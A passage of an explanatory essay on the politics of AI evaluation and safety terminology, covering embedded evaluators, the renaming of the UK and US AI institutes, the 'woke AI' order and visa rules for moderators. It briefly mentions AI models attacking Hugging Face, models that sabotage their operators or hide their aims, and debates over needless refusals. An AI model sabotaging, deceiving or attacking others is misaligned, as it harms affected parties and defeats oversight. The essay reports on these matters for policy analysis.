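In its summary, the foundation criticises METR, the organisation most likely to do the embedding, on different grounds. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither charge is evidence of a career in content moderation. Sacks's label, "EA minders", describes people from the side of AI safety concerned with extinction, whom Andreessen in 2023 had described as frustrated with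 the side concerned with speech. The claim therefore holds for a few individuals and some company teams, but is weak for the evaluators it was meant to discredit.

### The same unaccountable power?

This is the more serious charge. Nobody elected METR, and its staff would have something like an insider's view of some of the world's most important companies. "Unfireable" is an exaggeration, since the letter's signatories ask for protection against retaliation, not permanent jobs, but they plainly want to make evaluators hard to punish. Evaluators could also seriously harm a company by publishing what they find. Pressure from advertisers and the press changed how social platforms behaved, though neither had legal authority over them, and an evaluator's report might affect an AI company in the same way.

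Bank supervisors work for public agencies with legal powers and answer indirectly to elected officials. A nonprofit evaluator has less power than a bank supervisor but is also less accountable to the public.

The biggest difference from Twitter is that an embedded evaluator examines the company and reports on it in public, whereas a moderator could hide a user's post without the user ever finding out. Neither Amodei nor the signatories propose that evaluators should delete posts, close customers' accounts or rewrite a chatbot's answers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which works out the details, recommends starting with at least three subjects: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. The first two have no obvious connection with anyone's opinions.

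Leaving the companies alone doesn't remove unaccountable power either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks's alternative, product liability, at least puts decisions before a court. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, so liability does little to prevent the catastrophes that worry Amodei.

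Eleven days after Sacks's post, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read its terms as "police yourselves". But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluation. If that is right, outside checks are hard to regard as a project of one political side.

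### The same slope?

At least one example from trust and safety supports Andreessen's argument. Hardly anyone objects to the databases of image fingerprints used to detect child abuse material, but having such systems in place made it easier to extend them to other content. In 2016 the large platforms agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist propaganda. In 2021 the body that runs their database expanded it to cover attackers' manifestos, which journalists and historians may have good reasons to post.

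There are also signs of a slippery slope in the evaluator proposal. Anthropic adopted it voluntarily in September, but Amodei already wanted governments to require it of the other leading companies. By November he had put it into an outline for legislation, alongside risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. The letter's signatories also want conditions like theirs "codified, and enforced".

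But this slope leads to tighter control of how companies build AI. Critics have mostly assumed the further step to control of opinions. That step would most likely come through the word "alignment". An evaluator allowed to assess a model's alignment could start by testing whether it sabotages its operators and end by marking it down for its views on immigration. A written limit on what evaluators may assess would protect against this better than assurances would.

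Controls also shrink, which counts against the claim that their expansion is inevitable. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025. Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access for evaluators, but the agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on November 16 fall short of that, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Pressure over what chatbots say has also come from the right, as in the 2025 order against "woke AI". Controls do seem to have a tendency to expand, but the direction depends a good deal on who is applying the pressure.

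### Doubts that have nothing to do with censorship

A person can distrust the evaluators without believing any of this. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no money from the leading AI companies. People in the field also point out that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well placed to judge a lab's models. Both points are true, but a regulator might give the same reasons for hiring from the industry it regulates.

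Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the same problem across the Forum's twelve member organisations, many of which grew on effective altruist money. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charitable funder. If the "same people" theory were right, Bak-Coleman, who formerly studied misinformation at the University of Washington, would be expected to be an ally of the evaluators rather than a critic.

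The letter's conditions address only part of this. They rule out ownership by an AI company, other significant business with one, and payment that depends on the findings. For ties of marriage, friendship or shared donors, they ask evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Independent evaluators could still run poor tests. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raises questions about the state of the science as well as about independence. Curi quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, who complained that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities.

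These doubts are mostly the opposite of Sacks's. He fears evaluators who are too hostile to the companies, while a reader of Curi or Bak-Coleman would worry that they are too close. Public funding, or a rule against moving straight from a lab to its evaluator, would help with that closeness but do little about Sacks's concern.

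## How researchers and governments changed the words

Some people who feared extinction from AI had for years expected an attack like Sacks's. On September 23, 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, a writer using the name Yitz warned that AI companies were teaching the public to think of AI safety as censorship. The warning appeared in "Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage", a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in the field.

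### A warning from 2022

Yitz was writing mostly about image generators. OpenAI had banned customers from using DALL-E to make or edit realistic faces, and had described the ban as a way to minimise risk. Yitz suspected that companies made such rules mainly to protect themselves from blame. Yitz reasoned that once a company releases a model and describes it well enough for others to copy, anyone who wants the forbidden ability will have it within months, so a company that truly thought the ability dangerous would not release the model at all.

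Yitz also thought that filters could make AI less safe, because the model still produces the bad answers that a filter hides, and people may trust it more than they should. The argument aimed most directly at LessWrong's readers was that people who found the refusals silly or insulting would stop listening to anyone who talked about "safety", including researchers who worked on extinction risk and had nothing to do with the refusals.

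Yitz wanted companies to block less, and to admit when they blocked something for fear of a lawsuit. Yitz also wanted researchers to use different terms for reducing bias and for preventing extinction, and to explain the difference to journalists. If a company had to restrict sexual content, Yitz preferred that it leave the content out of the training data rather than refuse requests, because users would find that less oppressive. One reader objected that this was advice on hiding censorship from people, and that companies should make their restrictions obvious so that users know what is allowed. The objection seems right, and it is consistent with Yitz's advice to be honest about lawsuits.

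Other readers attacked the evidence, which was a handful of tweets with fewer than 1,000 likes each. One reader claimed to be able to find two opposing tweets for each one in the post. The tweets did not show what the public thought in 2022, but politicians and investors later made the complaint that Yitz predicted. It is unclear whether better wording would have prevented this. Companies had good reason to fear newspaper stories about offensive chatbots, so they would probably have restricted their models whatever the work was called, and the same critics would have disliked the restrictions.

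### "Security", "notkilleveryoneism" and "existential safety"

One reader pointed out that social platforms already used "safety" for work on problems such as pornography and racism, and suggested that people worried about extinction give up the word. Another proposed "security", which sounded more prestigious and came with a body of useful methods. Someone else compared AI to a boat. Boat security stops people from stealing the boat, while boat safety stops them from falling off, and AI alignment seemed closer to safety. Someone replied that, with advanced AI, the boat itself can think.

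So the word a person chooses depends partly on what they expect to go wrong. Security specialists plan for an intelligent opponent who looks for the weakest point in a defence. That approach fits threats from an AI that hides its aims from its operators or from criminals who use AI, but not an accident like the broken vase, which involves no opponent.

Yudkowsky had come to think that "AI safety" now meant whatever was easy to publish and fund, so he promoted a blunter term, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody could mistake for content moderation. But even people who shared his fears thought it sounded too ridiculous to spread, and a government would be unlikely to use it in the name of an institute. This left them without a name they liked. Critics called them "doomers", which many of them thought rude. One critic offered to stop as soon as they settled on another name, but predicted that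 people with other aims would attach themselves to any new name that caught on.

"AI existential safety" is a more sober term. According to Krueger, people popularised it to resist the broadening of "AI safety" that began around 2015. Because it is more precise, it is also harder to share. When Krueger joined the British government's institute, the other research director, Yarin Gal, described his own work as "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety", so the broader term let them work under one label.

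### One field or several?

By March 2024 the argument had reached the news. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wanted different names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans, because he thought people usually think better about different problems when they keep them separate. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes. His institute had helped spread the general term with its 2015 grants.

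Albergotti sided with them, arguing by analogy that the American agency that protects workers from injury would do that job worse if it also had to fight discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. This is a good argument for separate agencies, but a government could still call all their work "safety".

Alondra Nelson, who held that the field had been broad from the start, also cited American policy. In a speech around the time Britain announced its institute, Vice President Kamala Harris had included teenagers' mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers among AI safety issues. Nelson noted that these issues had some support in both parties. Her point fairly answers the worry that a broad definition must be partisan, but it applies less well to the ethnic make-up of generated pictures, the issue that caused the controversy.

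Each side has accused the other of blurring the terms on purpose. Yudkowsky guessed that people who worked on AI bias were broadening every term for the work of preventing extinction in order to stop that work. Someone on LessWrong accused people worried about extinction of blurring the terms themselves to win allies on the left. The examples included a Cambridge research centre that had tried to treat near-term and long-term harms as the same, an introductory course that listed a dozen or so left-wing concerns before AI takeover, and Biden's 2023 executive order, which the accuser described as largely about discrimination. That description is overstated, because equity was one of eight policy areas in the order and the reporting rule for the largest models came under safety. The other examples are more plausible, but they don't establish a motive. People like Harding and Kirk-Giannini define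 AI safety broadly because they think the definition is correct.

Some specialists want the two fields to work together more. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who has long experience in trust and safety, including at TikTok, argues that AI companies are repeating the mistakes of social media with less time to correct them. Platforms took years to set up a shared database for identifying terrorist material. Despite having been through that period, Meta still had a policy that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. She recommends that companies include child development experts on the teams that design AI for minors and publish the tests their models failed.

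Her case is strongest for companion chatbots, where the harm reaches a user through conversation, much as it does on a social network. Sharing reports of new kinds of harm across the industry, as she advises, would also help with misbehaving agents. But asking affected communities to help design products would have done little to stop OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face. She accepts that alignment and autonomous systems raise new technical problems. Closer ties would also make Sacks's accusation easier to believe, whether or not she is right.

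### Paris and Munich

On February 11, 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told an international summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead. He said this did not mean dismissing every safety concern, but like Andreessen, he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules that would protect them from competitors. He also recalled Gemini's depiction of George Washington as Black and promised that American AI would not become a tool of censorship. A listener could easily have concluded that safety rules and speech rules were the same subject.

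Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said of its scientists, "They are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The timing suggests that Britain wanted to please Washington, and both countries had just declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Kyle's stated reason, which may also be true, was that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do.

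### How much changed in Britain

The original plan did include bias. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers set out four areas for early tests:

- abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons;
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and manipulation;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
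- loss of human control.

In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on effects on society.

The UK government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, unless the institute had done little about bias in the meantime. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that his department would deal with bias through other schemes, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

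The renamed institute continued to work on loss of control. In Munich, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and he cited the International AI Safety Report, which has kept the word "safety". He also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team to study fraud and AI-made images of child abuse with the Home Office. Trust and safety teams have worked on both problems for years. The new name therefore separated disputed speech from nearly everything else, which is probably the division most critics of censorship would want, and left catastrophic risk grouped with the everyday work of a platform.

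The change had critics on the left too. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, published by the New York research group AI Now Institute, described the change as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, and warned that weaknesses in the models were themselves a security threat.

In July 2026 the UK government broke up Kyle's old department, which had handled the institute as well as online safety and disinformation. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute went to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and online safety and disinformation went to the culture department.

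The AI Security Institute still tests advanced models and does some research on society. In late 2026 it was featuring a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a topic from the 2023 list, and tests of hacking ability, in which recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Access to new models may now matter more to the institute than its name. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) passed on reports that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot force them to.

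### The American institute

The American institute's official remit was even wider, running from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Lutnick gave no example of the institute censoring anything, and it had mostly tested models and written voluntary guidelines. Blaming national security was also odd, because he made it the centre's main business and removed "safety" from the name.

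MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. That is largely right about testing for weapons and cyberattacks. The centre has since been renamed again, and in its current task list, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it promises to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors and resists foreign rules that would burden American companies. The list no longer includes privacy or workforce skills, and it does not explicitly mention losing control of AI, a concern the British kept.

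The centre's recent work is a little broader than the list. By December 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, had published guidance on preparing for incidents during model training and testing. This guidance could apply to cases like the Hugging Face attack. The centre was also asking for comments on how to measure how much AI helps people who want to cause harm.

It has not avoided politics entirely. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Testing for a rival state's propaganda is easy to defend as security work, but it is also a test of what a chatbot says about politics.

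### The order on "woke AI"

Britain told its institute to leave bias alone, whereas the American government took it up from the other side. On July 23, 2025, the White House published President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
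- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be nonpartisan, and its developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Few people would object to either principle as written, but they are difficult to apply because the order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and an official who looks only for that kind of slant will miss others. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately, so the order binds companies only when they sell to the government. But a company may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone, and ordinary users would then also get a model shaped by the government's preferences. Anyone who objected when Biden's officials pressed platforms about posts has some reason to worry about this, although a published purchasing rule is easier to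 challenge than a private phone call.

The administration also used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to take misinformation, diversity and climate change out of the agency's guide to managing AI risks. The plan came out a few hours before Trump signed that day's orders, according to CIO Dive.

### Visas for moderators

In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners who censor Americans. The obvious targets were foreign officials who threaten American platforms with arrests or fines. In December the department also targeted workers, telling consular officers to search applicants' work histories and social media for "fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety". Officers who found such work were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. Under this instruction, a person could be denied a visa for having removed images of child abuse.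 AI companies recruit from the same profession, so the instruction could affect their staff too.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study online platforms, sued over the policy. Masnick reports in *Trust & safety* that in July 2026 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the policy discriminated by viewpoint and violated the First Amendment. Boasberg wrote that the December categories described the "ordinary work" of researchers, fact checkers and platform employees, and had nothing to do with the use of foreign state power. A British academic at Notre Dame had told the court that she was censoring her own writing for fear of deportation. Boasberg declined to review individual visa refusals.

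Masnick, a longtime defender of the profession, goes further than the judge. He argues that only governments can censor protected speech, and that almost none of trust and safety is about removing content. The ruling doesn't depend on either claim. The first is sound as American constitutional law, though many people use "censorship" more loosely. The second is exaggerated, since removing posts is a large part of the job.

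### "Super Intelligence"

By 2026 "security" was the usual official word in Washington. That June Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" assigned tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the agency that protects civilian networks.

In July 2025, Trump complained that he couldn't stand the word "artificial" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). On September 29, 2026, he ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", which gave Lutnick's centre its third name.

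The order made the vocabulary harder to follow, though it had nothing to do with censorship. "Superintelligence" used to mean the hypothetical machines that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, but in American government documents it now covers ordinary chatbots. British officials still write "AI", except when they have to name their American partner, as in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).
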